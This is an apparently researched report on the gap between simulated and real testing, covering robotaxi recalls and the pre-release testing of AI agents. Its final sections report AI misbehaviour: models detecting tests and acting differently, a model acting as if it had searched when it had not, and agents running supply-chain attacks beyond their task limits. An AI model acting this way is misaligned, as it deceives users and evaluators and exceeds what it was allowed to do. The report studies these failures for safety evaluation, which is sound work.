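| Coverage among the cases repeated | 83% | 67% |
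| Simulated failures among all cases | about 2% | about 70% |
| Estimated coverage among all cases | about 16% | about 82% |

The correction reverses the ranking of the two experiments. In the track experiment, nearly all the simulated cases were safe, so even a small chance of real failure in each adds up to many missed failures. In the rover experiment, the search had concentrated on harmful patterns, so fewer cases passed in simulation and could turn out to fail in reality.

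Neither estimate is reliable. The 16% depends on a single unsafe run, from a case the researchers picked because it was close to unsafe ones. The true value of m could plausibly be less than 1%, which would put coverage well over 50%. The 82% depends on the 60 patterns being typical of the 600, but the researchers deliberately included extremes. The 70% is the typical result of a single search, not an exact count.

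The choice of which simulated cases to test on a track can also affect precision. Both unsafe cases in the track experiment came from the same cluster of pedestrian timings. The simulator also produced unsafe cases in which the pedestrian set off much later, but these were harder to stage with the track equipment, so nobody knows whether they would be unsafe in reality.

None of these percentages can replace our invented figure, that a simulator can represent 60 out of 100 accidents. Fremont and colleagues sampled the pedestrian's timings evenly from ranges they chose, and Sohail and colleagues searched for harmful noise, so neither set of cases reflects how often such situations occur in use or how serious they are.

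### Where the gap comes from

Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a driving test into six parts, each of which can be real or simulated. For example, a developer can put a real computer in a simulated car or surround a real car with simulated traffic. Most of the examples below come from Fremont and colleagues and from *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how simulation differs from reality for robots.

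| Part of the test | How simulation and reality can differ |
|---|---|
| Scenario | The real road slopes slightly where the simulated car drives as if it were flat |
| Other actors | Simulated people follow set paths or simple rules, while real ones can be irrational |
| Sensing | The simulated laser scanner returns fewer points, or the camera images look artificial |
| Localisation | A satellite positioning error makes the real car start from a slightly different place |
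| Vehicle dynamics | Real parts bend, slip and wear out, and a battery under load delivers less voltage |
| Computing hardware | The same software runs faster or slower, so commands arrive at a different moment |

Small differences between the simulation and reality can grow during a run, because the car's actions affect what its sensors detect next. If the simulated car turns slightly more sharply than the real one, its camera records a pedestrian from a different angle, and the software may then make a different decision.

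Fremont and colleagues measured this effect by feeding the pedestrian timings recorded on the track into the simulator. They simulated four track runs five times each. At the worst moment of each run, the real and simulated paths of the car differed by about 5 to 11 on a measure that counts one metre and one second equally. The repeated simulations also differed from one another, by about 1 to 4 on the same measure. The simulator always gives the same output for the same input, so this variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. The researchers concluded that the simulations resembled the track runs but were not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

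A developer doesn't need to remove every difference. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap:

> performance gap = | average performance in simulation − average performance in reality |

The gap between a system's performance in the simulator and in the real world is a poor guide to whether its failures match. A robot that copes with a wide range of friction will perform about equally well in both even if the simulator has the friction wrong. Suppose a taxi faces the same 100 situations in the simulator and on the road, and fails in five in the simulator and a completely different five on the road. If performance means the share of situations without a failure, the performance gap is zero, but precision and coverage are also zero because no situation causes a failure in both.

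Aljalbout and colleagues warn that software trained in a simulator can learn to exploit its inaccuracies. If the simulated tyres grip too well, the software may learn to brake too late. A developer who then tests it in the same simulator won't see the problem, because the test has the same error as the training. A second simulator may help, but Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that agreement between simulators doesn't show that they match reality. Both may well use the same simplified model of a tyre, for example.

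### What researchers have measured

Lambertenghi and colleagues searched the peer-reviewed literature from 2018 to May 2026 and found 235 studies that measure the gap between simulation and reality in driving tests or try to reduce it. Reducing it was at least part of the aim in 179 of them. Most concentrate on a single part of the problem, usually sensing (84 studies) or the scenario (51). Seven look at localisation in some way, but none treats it as the main concern. Only two model the timing of the computing hardware.

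The studies also tend to measure things that are several steps away from an accident:

| What the study measured | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or object detection | 107 |
| The path or behaviour of the vehicle | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Some studies appear in more than one row. Of the 235 studies, 34 (about 14%) report a safety outcome, and eight report pass/fail or disengagement rates. These counts may overstate how many studies have compared simulated outcomes with real ones, since a study can report collisions that happened only in simulation.

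More realistic images are valuable only if they change what the software does. Lambertenghi and colleagues explain that better images may leave a car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error may determine whether it brakes soon enough. To learn whether a difference in the simulator affects the test result, a researcher has to measure the sensor data, the car's behaviour and the result in the same experiment. Only three studies used measures from all four rows of the table, and Lambertenghi and colleagues could not tell how many of the 235 had traced a difference from the simulator to the test result.

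Companies may have much better evidence than they publish. A developer with a large fleet could compare thousands of real near misses with simulations of the same moments, but the review excluded industrial reports. Outsiders have trouble checking even the published work, because 80% of the studies released no code, data or other material.

### Correcting a simulator with a few real tests

If a simulator is often wrong, a developer can use some real tests to learn where. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does this with control variates, a standard statistical technique for improving an estimate from a small sample.

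Suppose the taxi's developer wants to know how dangerous roadworks at dusk are, on a scale from 0 to 1. It runs n situations both on a track and in the simulator, and another k situations in the simulator alone. The corrected estimate is:

> corrected danger = average real score in the paired tests + β × (average simulated score in the extra runs − average simulated score in the paired tests)

The part in brackets shows whether the paired tests happened to be unusually hard or easy. The number β determines how much to adjust for that:

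> β = k / (n + k) × (covariance of real and simulated scores) / (variance of simulated scores)

β is large when real scores rise and fall with simulated ones, which makes the correction matter, but if the two are unrelated, β is zero and the simulated scores don't affect the result.

In an example with invented numbers, ten paired tests give an average danger of 0.40 on the track and 0.30 in the simulator. Another 990 simulator runs average only 0.20, so the ten paired tests were harder than usual. If the real score rises by 0.8 on average when the simulated score rises by 1, β is 0.99 × 0.8, or about 0.79. The corrected danger is 0.40 + 0.79 × (0.20 − 0.30), or about 0.32.

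The benefit depends on the correlation between the real and simulated scores. Even with unlimited simulator runs, the technique can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most the square of that correlation, which is 81% for a correlation of 0.9, 25% for 0.5 and about 2% for 0.15.

Parashar and colleagues adapt the formula to choose which tests to run next. Testing every kind of situation for real is impractical, so they train a model on the real results they have and use its predictions in place of real scores. They then test situations that the corrected estimate rates as dangerous and that differ from those already tested, retrain the model and repeat. This can uncover failures that the simulator misses, which a search guided only by simulated failures would not target. If the model's predictions are biased, though, the formula makes them steadier but no less biased.

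The researchers tried the method on four tasks, and in only one of them did they test a physical machine:

| Task | Cheap stand-in | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Driving (nuPlan) | Replays of recorded drives, in which the car's choices change nothing | A simulation in which the car's choices affect what happens next |
| Robot arm grasping a drink can (SIMPLER) | A simulator | A second simulator with a different appearance and extra visual noise |
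| Four-legged robot following speed commands | A simulator | The physical robot |
| Detecting vehicles in images (KITTI) | Synthetic copies of street scenes | Recorded images of real streets |

They report finding up to twice as many failures as other methods with the same number of target tests. The simulated signal does not always explain this gain. In the driving task, its correlation with the target was only about 0.15 in the regions where failures occurred. When the researchers dropped it, the share of tests that found a failure rose slightly, from 32% to 35%, although the failures were a little less varied. The synthetic images helped much more in the image task, where the correlation was about 0.5. Using them raised the share of tests that found a failure from 14% to 24%, and the share of failures that the trained model could recognise from 18% to 49%.

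In the physical test, the researchers ran only 30 trials with the four-legged robot, ten chosen at random and 20 by the method, and did the whole procedure twice. About 60% of the trials were failures, compared with 50% for the rival method, and the results varied by about ten percentage points. The new method also found some severe failures, while the rival found none. But a failure meant that the robot didn't follow its speed command closely enough, and in the examples the researchers describe, its obstacle avoidance had stopped it near a cardboard box. The simulated robot also used different control software from the real one. The test shows that the method can work with real hardware, but it is weak evidence that the method can find dangerous faults.

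### What regulators ask for, and what simulation can support

The UN rules set credibility criteria for virtual testing tools, and Lambertenghi and colleagues mention separate guidelines from the UN Economic Commission for Europe on evaluating virtual testing software. They argue that researchers still have to turn such aims into measurable criteria, including how much simulation may differ from reality for a given claim.

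They also propose that researchers publish matched simulated and real runs with the full two-by-two table, and separate routine situations from borderline ones. A regulator could ask a manufacturer for the same data, but would also need to know how the manufacturer chose the situations, since a company can improve its coverage by repeating fewer of its simulated passes in real tests.

How good a simulator has to be depends on what the developer uses it for. The experiments best support using it to find candidates for real tests. On the track, runs of cases that had been unsafe in simulation were about nine times as likely to be unsafe as runs of cases that had been safe. A false alarm wastes one real test, which matters little if the simulator has made hundreds of others unnecessary.

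Developers also use simulation to compare two versions of their software. The comparison may be valid even if the simulator is inaccurate, as long as its errors affect both versions about equally. Neither experiment tested this assumption, which is least likely to hold when engineers have trained the new version in the simulator and the old one elsewhere.

Using simulation to declare a system safe has much weaker support. In the rover experiment, the real rover was unsafe in nearly half the cases that were safe in simulation. The track results were better, but one of the 15 runs of cases simulated as safe was a near miss with a pedestrian, a rate that would be unacceptable on a public road.

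Estimating an accident rate is even harder. If a simulator misses more real failures than it produces false ones, the estimated rate will be too low. In the invented table of 1,000 situations, the simulated taxi failed 50 times and the real one 200 times, so a developer who trusted the simulator would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of four, despite a precision of 90%. Real tests can correct the estimate, but only if the developer runs enough of them in situations that looked safe in simulation.

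## Whether the failures of deployed robotaxis were foreseen and fixed

A commercial fleet is a harder test of a developer's foresight than any track, because nobody picks the situations in advance. Waymo says its software drives billions of miles in simulation, but the company filed five safety recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. Two were for robotaxis driving into closed freeway lanes. The other three were for driving past stopped school buses, driving into flood water, and an incident in which a robotaxi moved off while a police officer was still holding it back.

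Manufacturers file safety recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. Waymo owns its robotaxis and can update their software remotely. According to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*, Waymo describes a software recall as notice that it intends to fix the software, and the cars don't have to leave the road. The filings include Waymo's own chronology of how it learned of each failure and what it did next. Waymo left the space for the cause of the defect blank in its filings on school buses, floods and the first group of freeway incidents, although it explained the school-bus failure under another heading.

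Failures like these reach the road in three main ways: nobody imagined the situation, somebody imagined it but the tests did not reproduce the failure, or the developer knew about the failure but did not completely fix it. To do better next time, the developer needs to know which of these happened. A more realistic simulator may be a waste of money if nobody imagined the situation, and so may another hazard analysis if the fix was incomplete.

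### Stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo's cars slowed down or stopped, but some then set off again while the bus was still loading or unloading. Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA on 10 December. The software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released a version that predicted other road users' intentions differently. A car waiting for a school bus could now calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way.

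Waymo deployed this version widely in mid-September, and its field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. An Atlanta television station broadcast a video of one case that month, which prompted NHTSA to open an investigation in October, and the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

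Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, while investigating a rise in the number of buses its cars had passed. Waymo updated all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It told NHTSA that it knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

Waymo's chief safety officer said the updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). But the Austin district counted at least five violations after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Some of these may have happened while Waymo was still installing the update. Wilkins's *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* reports that at least one came after 17 November, and that Waymo declined the district's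 request to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school.

The violations continued into 2026. In November, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, because most of the incidents it knew about had happened after the update. Waymo replied that its cars had received no citations since March, as quoted in Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because schools close for much of the summer and a car gets a citation only if somebody catches it. The first known violation, on 22 September 2025, did not lead to a citation.

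The designers had plainly thought about school buses, so a failure to imagine them can't explain the recall. The tests before the August release evidently did not reproduce the failure, or Waymo would presumably have held the release back. Lee and colleagues' method, which searches for cases where one system fails and another succeeds, suits this kind of fault. If Waymo had run such a search on its old and new software, with realistic school buses in the simulator, it might have found the problem before September. Nobody outside the company knows whether it ran one.

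The most obvious explanation for the later violations is that the repair was incomplete. Waymo deployed the update after what it called "successful validation", so its tests of the repair also failed to reveal the remaining problem. But the cars may also have had an older fault that the repair never addressed. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counted six incidents in the city since May 2025, and some may predate the August release that Waymo blamed. NHTSA's query is meant to identify the causes of the later incidents.

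### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, floodwater swept away an empty Waymo robotaxi on a San Antonio road with a 40-mile-an-hour speed limit. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car had detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going.

Waymo narrowed its operating limits the same day, using weather rules and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. Four days later it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The restrictions were only an interim remedy. In May, NHTSA asked the company for an amended report describing the final remedy, and Waymo does not appear to have filed it since.

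The interim remedy looked inadequate by May. Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas that month because its robotaxis were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The published accounts don't show whether these were fast roads, which would mean the new limits failed, or slower streets, in which case the limits may have worked as designed but covered too little.

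Waymo had anticipated floods. Its software could detect deep water, and two months before the accident the company had published a simulated scene of a flooded cul-de-sac. The failure was in the car's response. Perhaps no test put deep water on a fast road, or the simulated water was too harmless to show what would happen. The engineers may also have known that the car would slow rather than stop, and accepted this because a car that stops for every large puddle on a fast road will eventually cause a crash behind it. Such a deliberate trade-off wouldn't fit any of the three explanations. Nothing in the filing makes one of these accounts more likely than another.

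### Closed freeway lanes

Many real robotaxis have also driven into closed lanes, as the invented taxi did. The dates for April to June below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and the amended version that Waymo sent to NHTSA on 2 July. Waymo filed again on 19 November. The news articles *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (AutoSpies) and *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* (Tiền Phong, in Vietnamese) give details of that filing.

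| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six cases, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricted freeway driving again |
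| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installed new software in all affected cars, and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Cars entered closed lanes eight more times |
| 6 November | Waymo narrowed its operating limits to keep cars away from closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered closed lanes |
| 11 November | California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere |

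Waymo said the spring incidents happened because the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. When it filed the recall of 3,871 vehicles on 17 June, Waymo gave little detail about the software improvements it promised. According to the July version of the filing, the new software was better at recognising construction zones, ranked them above other hazards, and slowed the car down if it might already be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. Slowing down is a good idea even if recognition still fails sometimes, because it makes a mistake less dangerous.

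The autumn incidents show that these changes were not enough, but outsiders can't work out how much they helped without knowing the freeway mileage. There were 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. If the cars drove equally far on freeways each day in both periods, the rate per mile fell by about a fifth. If they drove three times as far each day in the autumn, it fell by nearly three-quarters. Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period and expanded its California service in August, so the autumn distance was probably greater.

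Counting incidents also exaggerates how much evidence there is. All 13 spring incidents happened on three days, because a single misunderstood closure can affect every car that passes it. Treating them as 13 independent failures would make an engineer too confident about the failure rate.

Waymo had considered construction zones years earlier. An illustration in a safety report (Waymo, 2020) shows its software detecting one ahead. The public filings don't show whether the company had tested its cars at freeway closures like those in Phoenix and the Bay Area. Waymo knew about the failure by June 2026, so the autumn incidents most likely happened because its fix was incomplete.

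Even so, a car can enter a closed lane for several reasons. According to Tiền Phong, the eight incidents up to 6 November involved lanes closed with cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles. Software that now recognises cones more reliably may still misread a patrol car, so the June repair might have fixed one cause of entering closed lanes and left another.

### California's freeway ban

Two incidents led to the ban. On 5 November, three robotaxis drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, one tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles carrying out a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, officers drive slowly from side to side across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

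The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on the state's freeways from 11 November, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". It announced the ban on 17 November. According to CBS News, the department noted that the new incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

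Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). That description is hard to reconcile with its cars entering closed lanes 24 times in seven months. But the company went further than California required by suspending freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It continued freeway testing with trained specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

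In late November 2026, the ban and the wider suspension were still in force, but Waymo's cars still carried passengers on city streets. The November recall covered 4,488 vehicles, and keeping them off freeways was again an interim remedy. Waymo was still working on the software repair, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

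### An officer directing traffic

Waymo filed another recall on 19 November, for the same 4,488 vehicles. It followed a collision on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. A robotaxi stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. Once the junction looked clear, the car drove forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. According to Tiền Phong, Waymo found that the software did not reliably keep following an officer's instruction once the officer was out of sight. Waymo linked no other collision to this fault.

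The first response in the published accounts is a software update that Waymo began installing in mid-September, about four months after the crash, and finished installing on 6 November. Two weeks later there was no public evidence that the failure had recurred, but two weeks is a very short time to judge a repair.

Whether anyone had imagined this situation depends on how specifically we describe it. Waymo had clearly planned for officers who direct traffic, since the car recognised the signal and obeyed it, but it may not have considered an officer who disappears behind a lorry. Similarly, the designers had allowed for school buses, but perhaps not for a car that wrongly calculates it is blocking one. Critics and defenders can make almost any failure look unforeseen or foreseen by choosing how much detail to include. The fairer test is whether an engineer who knew the general situation could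 reasonably have been expected to try the variation.

Waymo could probably have foreseen the failure with the hidden officer. People often walk behind vehicles, and a simulator would need little more than an officer and a passing lorry. Software that loses important information is also a familiar problem. In the Tempe accident, Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. We can't tell from the recall documents whether Waymo had run a test with a hidden officer. Perhaps nobody thought to simulate the situation, or perhaps the simulator didn't reproduce the failure.

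Hogan thinks driving is a social activity with endless exceptions, all of which will have to be "encountered and solved as they come". This view fits the traffic break better. A traffic break is a moving roadblock with no signs or cones, and drivers new to California find it confusing too. But the Highway Patrol uses traffic breaks regularly, so a developer could have learned about them by asking an officer.

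### Repairs before anyone is hurt

Waymo can argue that these recalls show its safety programme works. A spokesperson called the November filings "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo reported no injuries from the school-bus failures, the San Antonio flood or the autumn freeway incidents. It responded to each with a fleet-wide change, whereas when a human driver passes a stopped school bus, only that driver may learn from it. The company also reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have.

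The argument is right that repairing a failure after a harmless incident counts as prevention, even if the developer didn't foresee the failure. If the failure would have caused ten accidents over the next year, the repair can prevent most of them. How many it prevents depends on how soon the developer makes it and how well it works.

| Failure | First known case | First change across the fleet | Full repair |
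|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | Began 44 days later | 56 days later, but violations continued |
| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | Same day | Still in development in May |
| Closed lanes, spring | 11 April 2026 | At least 9 days later | 79 days later, but incidents resumed |
| Closed lanes, autumn | Early October 2026 | About 5 weeks later | Still in development in November |
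| Officer directing traffic | 8 May 2026 | Began about 4 months later | 182 days later |

Waymo's quickest response was to narrow its operating limits after the flood. A company can do this without understanding the fault, as long as it recognises where the fault might do harm. But narrowing the limits doesn't always work, as the three incidents on 9 November showed.

An earlier recall took much longer. Waymo's cars had 16 minor collisions with gates, chains and similar obstacles between 2022 and 2024, according to KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes*. The recall, which Waymo filed in May 2025, covered software from before a November 2024 release, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). NHTSA officials had noted that a competent driver would be expected to avoid some of the objects. Nobody was injured, but the problem was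 discovered slowly, through collisions over as long as two years.

Luck may also partly explain the absence of injuries. If every entry into a closed lane has the same, independent chance of a collision, eleven entries without one are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance as high as 24% per entry. The real chance is probably much lower, because cars in a closed lane can still detect and avoid workers and machinery, but eleven incidents are too few to show this.

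Learning from harmless incidents also helps little in the fleet-wide events that Koopman warns about. Waymo reported in a filing that a power cut in San Francisco led to 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a robotaxi, by the state regulator's definition, could not proceed without outside assistance. The car continued by itself after more than 96% of these stops, but the company had to retrieve the remaining cars manually and suspend its service.

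### Failures that leave no public trace

The recalls cover only the faults that reached deployed vehicles. If Waymo's engineers found a hundred dangerous faults in simulation last year and fixed them all before release, none would have led to an incident, a citation or a recall filing. We therefore can't conclude from five recalls that simulation doesn't work, because the count excludes any faults that simulation caught in time.

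Recall counts don't show what share of its dangerous failure modes a developer fixed before release. Suppose one developer starts with 100 and fixes 95, while another starts with ten and fixes five. If each then files five recalls, their public records look the same, even though the first anticipated 95% of its failures and the second only half. To distinguish them, we would need to know how many failures each found before release, which developers seldom publish.

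Repairs, too, get more attention from reporters and regulators when they fail, as the school-bus and freeway repairs did when the failures came back. So the recalls show that some of Waymo's repairs were inadequate, but we can't work out from them what share were. The number of filings also depends on how carefully a company monitors its cars. A company that never checked how its cars behaved around school buses might have nothing to report until a child was hurt.

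Waymo had considered the general situation in which each of the four kinds of failure occurred before its cars failed there. The recalls are therefore poor evidence that accidents come mainly from situations nobody could imagine. They also give little reason to think that imagining a situation and simulating billions of miles of driving will show a developer what can go wrong in it.

Comparing Waymo with its rivals doesn't solve the problem, because a smaller or newer fleet has had less opportunity to fail. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab, a driverless taxi, one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). A single day of service can't show whether Tesla anticipated failures better or worse than Waymo. Even after a year, Tesla could have fewer recalls either because it had found more faults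 beforehand or because its cars had encountered fewer situations that reveal faults, such as passing a school bus.

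## Whether tests of AI software agents reveal failures in time

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's internal systems. Developers can test agents much more easily than robotaxis. An agent works on files, web pages and other programs. Testers can copy these more faithfully than a road, and run thousands of copies at the same time. But an agent can do far more kinds of things than a car, and it may detect that it is being tested.

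### Simulated networks and offices

Testers give an agent a goal, some tools and rules about what it may touch, then record what it does. Some tests measure what the agent can do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, spent five months building Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional company, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

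AISI's forecast was wrong, but the model did what AISI had asked. The network was also easier to attack than many real ones. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the network had no security staff to respond, and that an error in its router settings let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

Other tests measure whether an agent stays within its instructions. It fails if it does something the user didn't authorise, such as attacking a computer outside the agreed limits, or gives a false account of what it did. Capability alone doesn't determine whether an agent passes.

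Simulating an ordinary workplace is harder, because an agent may use its tools hundreds of times in one task and each result can depend on what it changed earlier. A developer can't safely test an unreleased agent on live systems, since it might do the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* how OpenAI had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They started from about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used its coding agent. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code, past responses from similar tools and read-only versions of network services.

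To check realism, the researchers showed another model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. This judge wrongly picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the judge and the simulator were both versions of GPT-5.4, so the judge may have missed the same unrealistic details that the simulator did.

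### Why small tests miss rare failures

A small test of an agent, like a short road test, is unlikely to catch rare failures. If an agent fails with probability p on each of n independent tasks, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A test of 1,000 tasks therefore has a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a million tasks. Over a million tasks in real use, that failure has a 63% chance of happening at least once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that safety tests typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models answer billions a day.

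Their solution is to get more information from each query. A language model can respond differently each time it receives the same request, so it might refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful response the query's elicitation probability. If the queries have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one harmful response is:

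> 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Much of this risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, and a small test probably won't include them. But the researchers found that the highest probabilities tend to follow a pattern. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, then approximately:

> −log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

C and k are constants that the tester estimates from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Each time n grows tenfold, the logarithm of Q(n) shrinks by the same proportion. In this invented example it shrinks by a quarter:

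| Number of queries (n) | Logarithm of Q(n), base 10 | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | −6 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | −4.5 | about 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | −3.4 | about 1 in 2,400 |

A tester with 1,000 queries can measure the first two rows and extrapolate the others.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% of their forecasts for the riskiest query were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, which suggests that some of the remaining forecasts were off by a factor of thousands. Most of the probabilities were tiny, though, so even these large errors changed the estimated absolute risk very little.

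The evidence on agents' actions is weaker because the researchers used questions with two possible answers to test whether models would seek power or resist being switched off. They caution that a model may behave differently on an open-ended task. The method also depends on future queries resembling those in the test, which is unlikely if attackers adapt or people start using the model for something new.

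*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies importance sampling to agents, because with a billion users even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen often. The tester has to make failures more common across all the routes by which an agent might reach them, and overlooking a route causes the same problem as the fog in the taxi example. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) builds on the idea behind the Good-Turing estimate to help developers judge when the chance of an unseen failure is small enough for release. It also allows for tasks that are more or less common in testing than in use, although no weighting can correct for a task that testers never try.

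### Forecasts that OpenAI checked after release

Williams and colleagues tested whether OpenAI could predict how often its models would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took real conversations with an older model, removed the last response and had the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then counted the failures. After the new model's release, the researchers applied the same grader to its real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

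The method correctly forecast the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a type of misbehaviour became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts got the direction right in seven. But for GPT-5.4, the method beat a forecast of no change in only 11 of 20 categories, and it was no better overall on the researchers' main statistical measure.

GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The researchers forecast that this would happen 1.7 times per 100,000 turns of conversation, but it happened 35.2 times, about 21 times as often. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the real service, and estimate that without those differences their worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging if engineers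 can make the set-ups match, but a developer relying on the original forecast would have greatly underestimated the problem.

This "calculator hacking", which first appeared with GPT-5.1, was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. They say their automated audit would have found it before release, but they ran the audit only afterwards. The method is also likely to miss very rare failures. A catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

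### When a model recognises a test

A language model might behave more carefully during a test if something in the task suggests that nobody needs the work done, whereas a robotaxi's software does not normally drive more carefully because it is on a test track.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The cues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question. It classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, so reusing real conversations to build the simulations removes most of these cues.

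These figures show that the model can recognise a test when asked, but they don't show whether it was thinking about one at the time. The researchers also examined the reasoning the model wrote while it worked. In 26.8% of cases in tests designed to reveal scheming, it explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of cases in real use. However, a model could suspect a test without writing this down.

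OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment tests, which measure whether a model acts as people intend. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is, while one that breaks a rule because it thinks the targets are fake may look more dangerous than it is.

It can be difficult to hide from an agent that it is being tested. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep agents away from outside systems, had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators. Replaying old conversations doesn't completely solve this problem, because they contain few of the extreme situations that worry developers most. Testers have to invent those situations, and an agent can probably recognise an invented emergency as a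 test more easily than a routine request, such as fixing a spreadsheet.

### GPT-6 Astra and the release OpenAI cancelled

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September 2026. In some simulations, the agent could carry out a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people's programs depend on, against targets outside the limits of its task. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 completed none, but Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that AISI gave it fewer tests.

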